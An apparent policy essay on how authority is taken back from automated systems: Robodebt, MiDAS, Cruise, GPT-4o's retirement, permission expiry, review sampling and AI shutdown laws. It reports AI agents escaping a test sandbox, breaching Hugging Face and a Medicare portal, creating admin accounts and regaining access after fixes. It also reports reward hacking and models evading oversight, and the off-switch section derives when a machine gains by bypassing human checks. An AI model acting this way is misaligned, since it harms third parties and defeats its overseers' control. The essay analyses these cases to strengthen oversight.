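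The participants had probably lost practice and patience more than skill, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. Those who mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar drop with logic puzzles. They also found that people's results with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. This is a problem for a principal, whose records will mostly cover assisted work.

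The evidence is still limited. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez reviewed research on doctors' use of AI and concluded that the findings of harm came from single studies or weakly designed ones, and did not establish how large or lasting the effects were. Nobody has yet measured how relying on AI for most of a task affects an organisation's staff after five or ten years.

### Planning the exit

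A principal can prepare to end a delegation while the delegate is still doing the job well. It needs a few employees who regularly do some of the work themselves, since people who only manage the contract will lose touch with how the work is done. A small town that cannot afford such employees might share a team with its neighbours.

The contract should require the delegate to hand over a full copy of the records, with instructions, at regular intervals and in a format that other software can read. The principal should load each copy into another system, because an untested copy may be unusable.

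A second supplier is most useful if it already has a share of the work. Splitting the work costs more, because the principal gives up some of the savings from buying everything from one supplier. With AI, the second supplier also needs to use a different model, since two products built on Claude would both have failed the Pentagon in March 2026.

An exit plan should estimate how much it would cost to replace the delegate and how long it would take, and name who will do the work in the meantime. The principal can check those estimates by rehearsing the handover, for example by running one office without the delegate for a week each year. In San Francisco, such a test would have shown that only Terry Childs could administer the city's network.

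When the delegate is an AI system, the rehearsal has to measure how well people work with it switched off. The Polish centres could do this because they had days without AI. Nearly half of the doctors' examinations in the second period were unassisted, yet the detection rate still fell, so those days may not have been enough to preserve their skill. Regular unassisted work may therefore be better at revealing a loss of skill than at preventing one.

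The drafter can also use the rehearsal to set the contract's notice period. If a handover takes nine months, the contract should require the delegate to continue on the existing terms for at least nine months after either side gives notice.

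## How authority has been withdrawn from automated systems

A government may keep relying on software even when its officials could do the work. Michigan and Australia each let software decide which benefit claimants owed the government money, a job that officials had done before. Either government could have returned the job to officials, but Michigan took almost two years to do so and Australia more than four, partly because both had expected the software to bring in money.

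### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the name critics gave to a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* traces it to a 2015 budget measure. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

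Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. The software spreads her A$26,000 income evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. An expert who advised the royal commission wrote in The Conversation that students were especially vulnerable to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not match.

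An official used to check each case before the department sent a notice. *Automating Public Services*, a Data Justice Lab study (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), reports that ending this check took the department from about 20,000 notices a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients had 21 days to correct a discrepancy and sometimes needed paperwork from seven years earlier. Many never saw the letter and learned of the debt from a collector.

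Counts of the people affected vary, probably because they measure different stages. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices.

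Income averaging broke the Social Security Act, so Parliament had never given the department the power to use it. Officials had plenty of warning. The national ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017, and tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep sending notices to everyone else.

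Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, finally challenged Robodebt's method itself in the Federal Court, and the lawsuit ended the scheme. According to news reports cited by Redden and colleagues, the government dropped the key part of the scheme on 19 November 2019, before the case ended, and admitted on 27 November that it was unlawful.

Compensation took much longer. In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million, and that November it settled a class action. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the total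 cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the government had wrongly collected.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The state later acknowledged that the software could find that a claimant had committed fraud and impose large fines without any official checking the result (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The software also searched six years of old claims. The agency then seized people's wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

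Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly labelled about 40,000 people as fraudsters, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Sources disagree about what its well-known 93 percent error rate covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies the figure to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, while InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed. The narrower version seems safer, since 93 percent of 50,000 would be 46,500 false findings, more than the number of people reported as wrongly labelled. Under both versions, the state fined people on findings that were nearly always wrong when nobody checked them.

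Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its MiDAS software to decide fraud cases automatically in September 2015. Redden and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. The state withdrew only the power to decide fraud, so it could keep using MiDAS to process ordinary claims. In 2017, the legislature passed a law requiring officials to make fraud decisions, which prevents the agency from quietly automating them again.

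A separate class action began in 2015. The state agreed in October 2022 to settle it for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions had stopped. Only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim.

### Cruise's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped driverless cars run by the company Cruise 22 days after a crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

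Cruise met officials the next day and played them a video that ended at the vehicle's first stop. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company did not mention the vehicle's second movement, and the department learned of it from another government agency. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, so getting the evidence took half of the 22 days before the suspension.

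The California DMV can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an "unreasonable risk to public safety", a lower legal standard than a court would have needed to award damages. It suspended Cruise after finding that the company's cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two more grounds, which concern the risks of Cruise's testing. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, and the DMV would then have to hold one within 21 days, but a request would not delay the suspension.

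The DMV could act fast because Cruise's driverless cars could not legally operate without a permit, and police could impound any that did. The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults before it could return, whereas Robodebt's recipients had to show that the government was wrong. Stopping the cars also caused the public little disruption, since driverless taxis had gained full access to San Francisco only two months earlier (Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023)).

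The DMV also had no stake in Cruise's income. It withdrew only the permissions that the crash had called into question, and let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver in the car.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, without anyone's permission. It removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but so many users objected that it soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

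GPT-4o had little formal authority, but people had come to rely on it for tasks, advice and company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing and reports that some users had grown attached to it. Customers got OpenAI to reverse an earlier decision to withdraw the model, much as other people outside the company's decision-making had got it to reverse the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023. Users' affection for a system is a poor guide to whether it is safe or useful, especially if its makers have trained it to be agreeable.

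OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT worked. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that could still be several hundred thousand people. Six months with both models available had given most other users time to switch.

The withdrawal was also partial, since OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own replacements.

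### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues investigated why governments give up automated systems. Between February and September 2020, they asked experts for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites. They covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and found 61 systems that agencies had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 31 ended after agencies had put them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were subject to bans or moratoriums, mostly before any use.

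The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute, so one system can count several times.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency or government doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including nine city bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, bias or fairness | 13 |
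| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |

An agency's own doubts were the most common factor in withdrawing automated systems. Sweden switched off a system that enforced the conditions of an unemployment benefit after a 2018 review found that 10 to 15 percent of its decisions were wrong. Police in England's West Midlands tested a tool for predicting gun and knife crime. Its developers had called it up to 75 percent accurate, but the police found it 14 to 19 percent accurate in their area, and their ethics committee rejected further work on it.

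Of the 19 legal actions, nine were votes by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, and ten were legal challenges, mostly lawsuits. Eight of the ten challenges succeeded. In one of them, a Dutch court ruled in 2020 against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud that the government had used since 2008 and put into law in 2014. Unlike Robodebt, SyRI had a legislature's approval, but the court held that the law approving it was itself unlawful because it did not fairly balance the fight against fraud with people's privacy.

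A few systems ended on a date set in advance. Ottawa's police tried a facial recognition system for three months and did not continue using it. Hackney, a London borough, dropped a tool for identifying families at risk at the end of its pilot. Sunderland let a five-year data contract with Palantir expire, though it may have planned to from the start.

Bristol's case comes closest to what supporters of sunset clauses hope for. The city had used software to score benefit claims for fraud risk since 2014. When the contract came up for renewal in 2020, officials reviewed the results, found that the software had saved little work and caught very few frauds, and did not renew it. The contract set the deadline, however, and no legislature had to vote.

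### Which instruments worked, and how fast

| System | Who stopped it | Instrument | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The government, facing a test case | Executive decision, then a court order | More than 4 years |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | The state agency, under federal pressure and a lawsuit | Agency decision, later made law | Almost 2 years |
| SyRI | A Dutch court | Judgment against the law behind it | 12 years from first use |
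| Cruise | California's DMV | Permit suspension | 22 days from the crash |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Owner's decision | 6 months from the first attempt |
| Bristol's risk scoring | The city council | Contract not renewed | About 6 years |

No legislative vote or statutory expiry date ended any of these six systems. Lawsuits contributed to three of the endings, and a regulator caused one. This fits the idea that courts, regulators and public pressure are mainly responsible for ending automated systems, but the wider study supports it less clearly. It counts nine council bans, almost as many as the ten legal challenges, and more cases of agencies' own doubts than of either.

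City councils usually banned technology that their police had not yet adopted or had already dropped. Santa Cruz, California, for example, voted to ban predictive policing in 2020, three years after its police said they had stopped using it. Michigan also passed its law on fraud decisions after the practice had ended. Lawsuits more often stopped systems that were still running, since someone usually has to suffer harm before suing.

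Courts are slow for the same reason, and they can also make things worse, as British courts did when they trusted Horizon's figures. Regulators are faster, but only where the law requires permission before a system is used. No outside body had to license Robodebt or MiDAS, so the agencies that used the software also decided whether it was good enough.

Public pressure can force the withdrawal of a system within days when many people see the same failure at once. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to award school-leaving grades because exams had been cancelled during the pandemic. About 40 percent of English students received lower grades than their teachers had assessed. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm within days. By contrast, people received Robodebt notices individually, and many had no way of knowing that thousands of others had the same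 problem. Public pressure can also restore a system, as it did with GPT-4o.

### How much so few cases can show

The 61 systems cannot show which instrument works best, because they include only systems that had ended and left some public trace. A lawsuit or newspaper investigation leaves plenty of evidence, but an agency that quietly lets a licence lapse may leave none. In August 2018 the Los Angeles police suspended a program for identifying likely offenders, and the public did not find out until the following spring. The sample therefore probably exaggerates the role of courts and the press.

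The larger gap is the missing count of systems that nobody stopped. Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems, of which 50 have an expiry date. Five of the 50 end on that date, and courts end 19 of the other 950. A list of cancelled systems would include 19 ended by courts and only five by expiry dates, even though expiry dates ended one in ten of the systems that had them and courts ended one in 50 of the rest.

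Hardly any statutes seem to have given an automated system an expiry date, so there is little evidence on whether one would work. The thirteen American cities that banned facial recognition are counted as separate cases, but they acted within a short period and often in response to the same research and campaigns, so the cases are less independent than they look. All the data end in September 2020, before governments and companies had begun to use chatbots widely.

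Cruise and the two benefit systems all had serious faults that someone had noticed, but only Cruise was stopped within weeks. It was also the only one that an outside body with nothing to gain from the system could order to stop until its operator proved that it was safe to resume. That power may explain the difference, but three cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as a street accident being more visible than a letter about a debt.

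Better evidence would need a list of the systems in use, with when each began and who could end it. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York had started publishing lists of their algorithms by the time Redden and colleagues wrote. If cities keep the entries for closed systems, researchers could compare those systems with the ones still in use.

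## Giving an AI system authority that can be taken back

Robodebt applied one formula to every case, so a single lawsuit over the formula could end the scheme. An AI agent produces text and also acts through software tools or accounts, and it may handle each case differently. Its mistakes are harder to predict or trace to one cause, and it can make many before anyone notices. The methods that legislatures, voters and shareholders use to take authority back are mostly designed for delegates that act more slowly.

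### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose a public health service lets an agent decide patients' claims for hospital travel costs, and the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day. If each decision had to wait 60 days for possible objections before taking effect, as Hoover's reorganisation orders did, 600,000 would be pending at any time. Officials could not read them all, and patients would wait two months for their money. If decisions took effect at once and the health service needed nine days to discover a fault, the agent would have made 90,000 decisions by then.

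In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack to its own agents. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led it to discover the connection on 20 July, and it disclosed its involvement a day later.

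Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI's on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. When the company dealt with a related security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time, but the people making that decision were not told what some of its staff knew.

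On 18 June (19 June local time), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

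At 10,000 decisions a day, an agent would make 840,000 decisions in the 12 weeks between the breach and OpenAI's email disclosing it. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The government had never given the agent any authority, so it had none to revoke. It could protect itself only if the company noticed what its agent had done and reported it.

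A health service would probably notice a fault sooner, because it would be watching one agent do one job, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs. The companies can also speed up detection. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). In the example, the agent would still make 20,000 decisions in 48 hours.

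### Permissions that expire

An expiry date is easier to enforce on software than on a president, because the agent's access can stop working automatically. If the health service gives its agent permission for one hour and nobody renews it, the agent can make at most about 417 more decisions.

Somebody has to renew the permission 24 times a day, so the health service will soon have software do it. The permission is then permanent in practice, much like the Commission's automatically renewed powers under Article 97 of the AI Act. Expiry gives the health service control only if renewal depends on something the agent cannot supply, such as a member of staff approving a sample of the previous day's decisions. If nobody checks the sample, the permission lapses, claims start to wait, and managers soon notice that the checking has stopped.

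An agent may also be halfway through a task when its permission ends. It might have closed a patient's old claim without opening the corrected one. The equivalent of a savings clause would let the agent finish the steps it had begun, or require it to undo them, within a few minutes. A longer exception would recreate the problem of the independent counsels, who decided for themselves when their work was over.

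The prospect of renewal influences the company that sells an AI system, though it may not influence the system itself. The health service therefore needs two expiry dates, an early one for the agent's access and a later one, perhaps after a year, for the supplier's contract.

### Approval before action

If staff need three minutes to check each decision, checking 10,000 takes 500 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 63 people. With that many checkers, the health service would save little by using the agent. It would more likely employ fewer people and press them to work faster, and they would approve decisions without reading them.

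Approval is practical for a small share of decisions. Suppose 5 percent are refusals that might make a patient miss treatment. Checking those 500 takes 25 staff hours a day, or the work of just over three people. The agent should not decide which refusals belong in this group, because a delegate that labels its own decisions can escape review, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did in 2025. The health service can identify them from the appointment dates in its own records.

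Staff can check a random sample of the rest. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and a fault affects ten of them. A 5 percent sample has a 40 percent chance of including at least one faulty decision on any given day, and a 79 percent chance over three days, by which time the agent will have made about 30 faulty decisions. This assumes that staff check the sample every day and recognise a faulty decision when they see one. If they checked a sample of the same size only once a month, the fault could continue for most of a month.

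### Holding periods, limits and reversible actions

The health service can also reduce the damage an undiscovered fault does. The table assumes that the service discovers the fault nine days after it begins and can cancel any decision that has not yet taken effect.

| Restriction on the agent | Decisions in effect when the fault is discovered |
|---|---|
| None | 90,000 |
| Each decision waits one day | 80,000 |
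| Each decision waits seven days | 20,000 |
| At most 1,000 decisions a day | 9,000 |
| Staff approve the 5 percent that are hard to undo | 90,000, of which staff approved 4,500 and the agency can reverse the other 85,500 |

The holding periods may be less useful in practice than they look in the table. If the health service learns of faults from patients who complain about a missing payment, a seven-day wait also delays the complaints by seven days. The service then discovers the fault on day 16, when 90,000 decisions have taken effect, the same number as with no wait. A holding period helps only if someone examines decisions during it, or if patients receive notice of a decision before it takes effect.

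Limits on scope work even if no one notices a fault. If the agent can pay no more than $100 a claim, nine days of faulty payments cannot cost more than $9 million, and a daily budget of $200,000 would lower that maximum to $1.8 million. But genuine claims above the limit have to wait for a person.

Reversible decisions take work to reverse. At ten minutes each, correcting 85,500 decisions would take 14,250 hours, about a year's work for seven people. Robodebt took years to undo, although most of its decisions were only demands for money. An agency that calls its decisions reversible should therefore estimate how much work it would take to reverse them all, and test the reversal procedure on a few hundred.

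### Revoking credentials

An AI agent acts through credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to accounts and data. Revoking them is like ending a human agent's authority by giving notice, except that no one has to notify the AI agent, because its credentials stop working.

OpenAI tried to take back access from its agents a week before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July it revoked credentials the agents had used to take over an internal system, then blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access through a different weakness. When responders returned to the problem on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created for themselves (OpenAI). The agents had also read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, and a careful owner would have to replace them all.

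OpenAI could not revoke some of the keys because they were Hugging Face users' credentials, which the agents had found exposed on the public internet. Only Hugging Face or those users could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them by the time OpenAI called. Revocation takes back only the authority that the principal granted, so an agent that can collect other people's credentials also needs limits on where it can connect.

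Even honest agents raise the older problem of apparent authority, since a supplier may not know that a firm has dismissed its mechanic. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent carry a credential showing whom it acts for and what it may do. Others could check the credential, and the person the agent acts for could revoke it. Because software can check an agent's authority almost instantly, this would remove the main justification for protecting third parties who didn't know that the authority had ended.

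There are two good objections. A credential that names the person behind every agent would let websites track people who would rather stay anonymous, though an issuer could vouch for a person without revealing the name. The scheme also depends on websites refusing agents without a credential, since agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would have had no reason to present one. Revocable identity is therefore more useful for managing agents that follow the rules than for stopping those that break them, but most disputes about authority will probably involve agents that follow the rules.

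### Replacing the model

Replacing the model that runs an agent is like removing an office-holder, since the new model receives the same permissions. The new model can also inherit the old one's fault. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, so it stopped work on the model that led the attack and on models derived from it. On 19 July a different internal model had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A replacement model therefore needs a clean system as well as different training.

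Unlike an official, a model can also run in many copies, all of which have to be shut down. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models, and the company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on, but a developer that had published its model for download could not have recalled the copies.

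The threat of removal seems to have changed how California judges sentenced defendants. The same threat probably would not improve a model, and a model that changed its behaviour to avoid replacement would be harder to assess. The health service also needs people who can do the work while it changes models, and it may not have them if its staff have lost the skill.

### Would a system let someone switch it off?

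These tools work better if the system does not resist them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that serves a person would leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the machine moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims for the best result for the person but is unsure what that is.

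Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the machine can't tell which. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is better because the person has information that the machine lacks.

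But people make mistakes. If the person misjudges good and bad actions alike a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. At an error rate of one third, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. Above that rate, the machine serves the person better by ignoring the switch.

A careless reviewer who approves everything makes waiting worth exactly 4, so the check is useless but the machine has no reason to avoid it. An overcautious reviewer who stops every bad action but also blocks more than half of the good ones makes waiting worth less than 4, which gives the machine a reason to bypass the check.

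The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If it knows the action is good, acting is worth 10 and waiting can't be worth more. At 99 percent confidence, acting is worth 9.7, and waiting is worth more only if the person is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. A machine that learns from each answer will become more certain, so the case for deference weakens as the machine improves.

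All of this assumes that the machine wants what is best for the person, estimates the odds correctly and loses nothing by waiting. If waiting loses one point, perhaps because a patient's claim is late, it stops being worthwhile at an error rate of a quarter instead of a third. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and treats the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

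*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine have different information. Suppose the machine can tell good actions from bad ones but the person cannot, and only 60 percent are good. The average action is then worth −2, so a sensible person stops them all. A machine that knows a particular action is good would serve the person better by going ahead. Even a well-meaning machine and a careful person can therefore disagree about whether to use the switch.

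In tests, some existing models have resisted or evaded oversight. Whoever grants authority to an AI system should therefore not rely on it to stop when told, and should put the off switch where the system cannot reach it. The off-switch game is still useful for designing human review, because it suggests that sending reviewers fewer cases, with better information about each, makes their control more valuable as well as reducing their workload.

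### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Utah uses several of these controls. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend enforcement of certain rules for companies testing AI services. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic use AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it may renew only drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

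Doctronic's agreement with the office lasts 12 months. The office can end it at any time for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply again. Doctronic can request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ends, and the office must decide before the term runs out. The agreement therefore expires unless the company asks for an extension and the office grants it.

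Supervision decreases in stages. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives them. They then check 5 to 10 percent each month. These numbers suit a small trial. An agent that handled 10,000 patients a day would pass through the first two stages in three hours, so a larger grant of authority would also need a minimum number of days at each stage.

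The trial started in January 2026, more than two months into the 12-month term. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, shows that about three months after the launch the trial was still in its first stage, with a licensed practitioner authorising every prescription renewal. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Starting the term with the first patient would have left more time to collect evidence before the decision on whether to renew the agreement.

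The doctors on Utah's medical licensing board had no power to end the trial. The head of the board said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news (KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Eleven of the 14 members asked the state to halt it in a letter of 20 April, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state declined, saying the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". The state did remove two drugs from the list. The office that had granted the authority also decided whether to withdraw it, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with MiDAS.

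Utah announced three more health trials on 5 October 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One lets Nolla Health's AI choose and prescribe acne creams without a doctor writing the prescription. This time the company met with the licensing board first, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

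Utah could end any of these trials tomorrow with little harm, because patients can still go to a doctor. This is partly because the trials are small. If most of the state renewed prescriptions this way and clinics had cut their staff, the office would still have the legal power to end the program but would have much more reason to hesitate.

### Powers to order a shutdown

Unlike Cruise's cars, most AI systems do not need a permit, so governments are seeking the power to stop a system already in use.

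Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots. It can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers only models on the EU market, so it would probably not have applied to the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

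The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

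The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but it might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and the main model was not for release. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and the health service's agent would make 150,000 decisions in that time.

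In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required shutdown mechanisms. In September 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to develop such mechanisms (Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). He asked for recommendations by 15 November, according to UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*.

The resulting proposal would let the state issue binding shutdown orders if a company could not or would not contain a grave danger. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that an order would stay in force while the company appealed. This matters because appeals can be slow. Importers kept paying the emergency tariffs for months after lower courts had ruled against the tariffs. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent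 catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a shutdown worked. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to turn the proposal into law.

The proposal concedes that the state would struggle to disable models already running on outside servers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects more broadly that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop or when it would be justified.

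Deciding what to stop is probably the hardest part. Thousands of hospitals, banks and offices may use the same model, so shutting it down would disrupt all of them over a fault in one. A regulator would struggle to make the threat of a shutdown credible, as sunset reviewers did with public utility commissions. A law on AI could instead let regulators suspend one use of a model, or its access to certain tools, much as California suspended only some of Cruise's permits. Regulators could reserve a full shutdown for the worst cases.

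### Dependence and ordinary controls

Some researchers think shutdown powers address the wrong danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any system disobeying an order. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of the work, people would keep their votes and legal rights but have less influence to back them up. Each decision to replace people with AI would make sense to whoever made it, and anyone who held back would be at a competitive disadvantage. If AI systems had done most of the work at OpenAI in 2023, its employees would not have had the leverage to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal.

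In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect institutions to adapt. They compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity, which spread over decades because organisations had to change how they worked. They think people can control AI systems through methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access, without relying on the systems' good intentions, and that more human work will consist of such supervision.

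The July attack gives their view some support. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic review system would also have flagged many of the agents' actions. The company had left these protections off to measure what the models could do. On this account, known precautions would have worked if the company had used them. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after the attack, against behaviour it already knew about, and its agents had taken only three days to get around the repairs of 5 July.

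The two sides disagree mainly about speed. If organisations adopt AI over decades, they can notice that they are losing skills and rebuild them. If competition makes them adopt it in a few years, they may discover the loss only when they try to stop using it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on how earlier technologies spread, but those technologies did not take over decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues do not show how much dependence is too much.

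Ordinary controls, which are available now, seem the right answer to incidents like those of 2026, but they do little about dependence. Under a shutdown law, a government could have the legal power to switch off a system and still be unable to do without it. A yearly rehearsal without the agent would show the health service how dependent it had become. If the backlog of claims grew each time, officials would know that they were losing the ability to take the work back, even though their legal power to do so had not changed.
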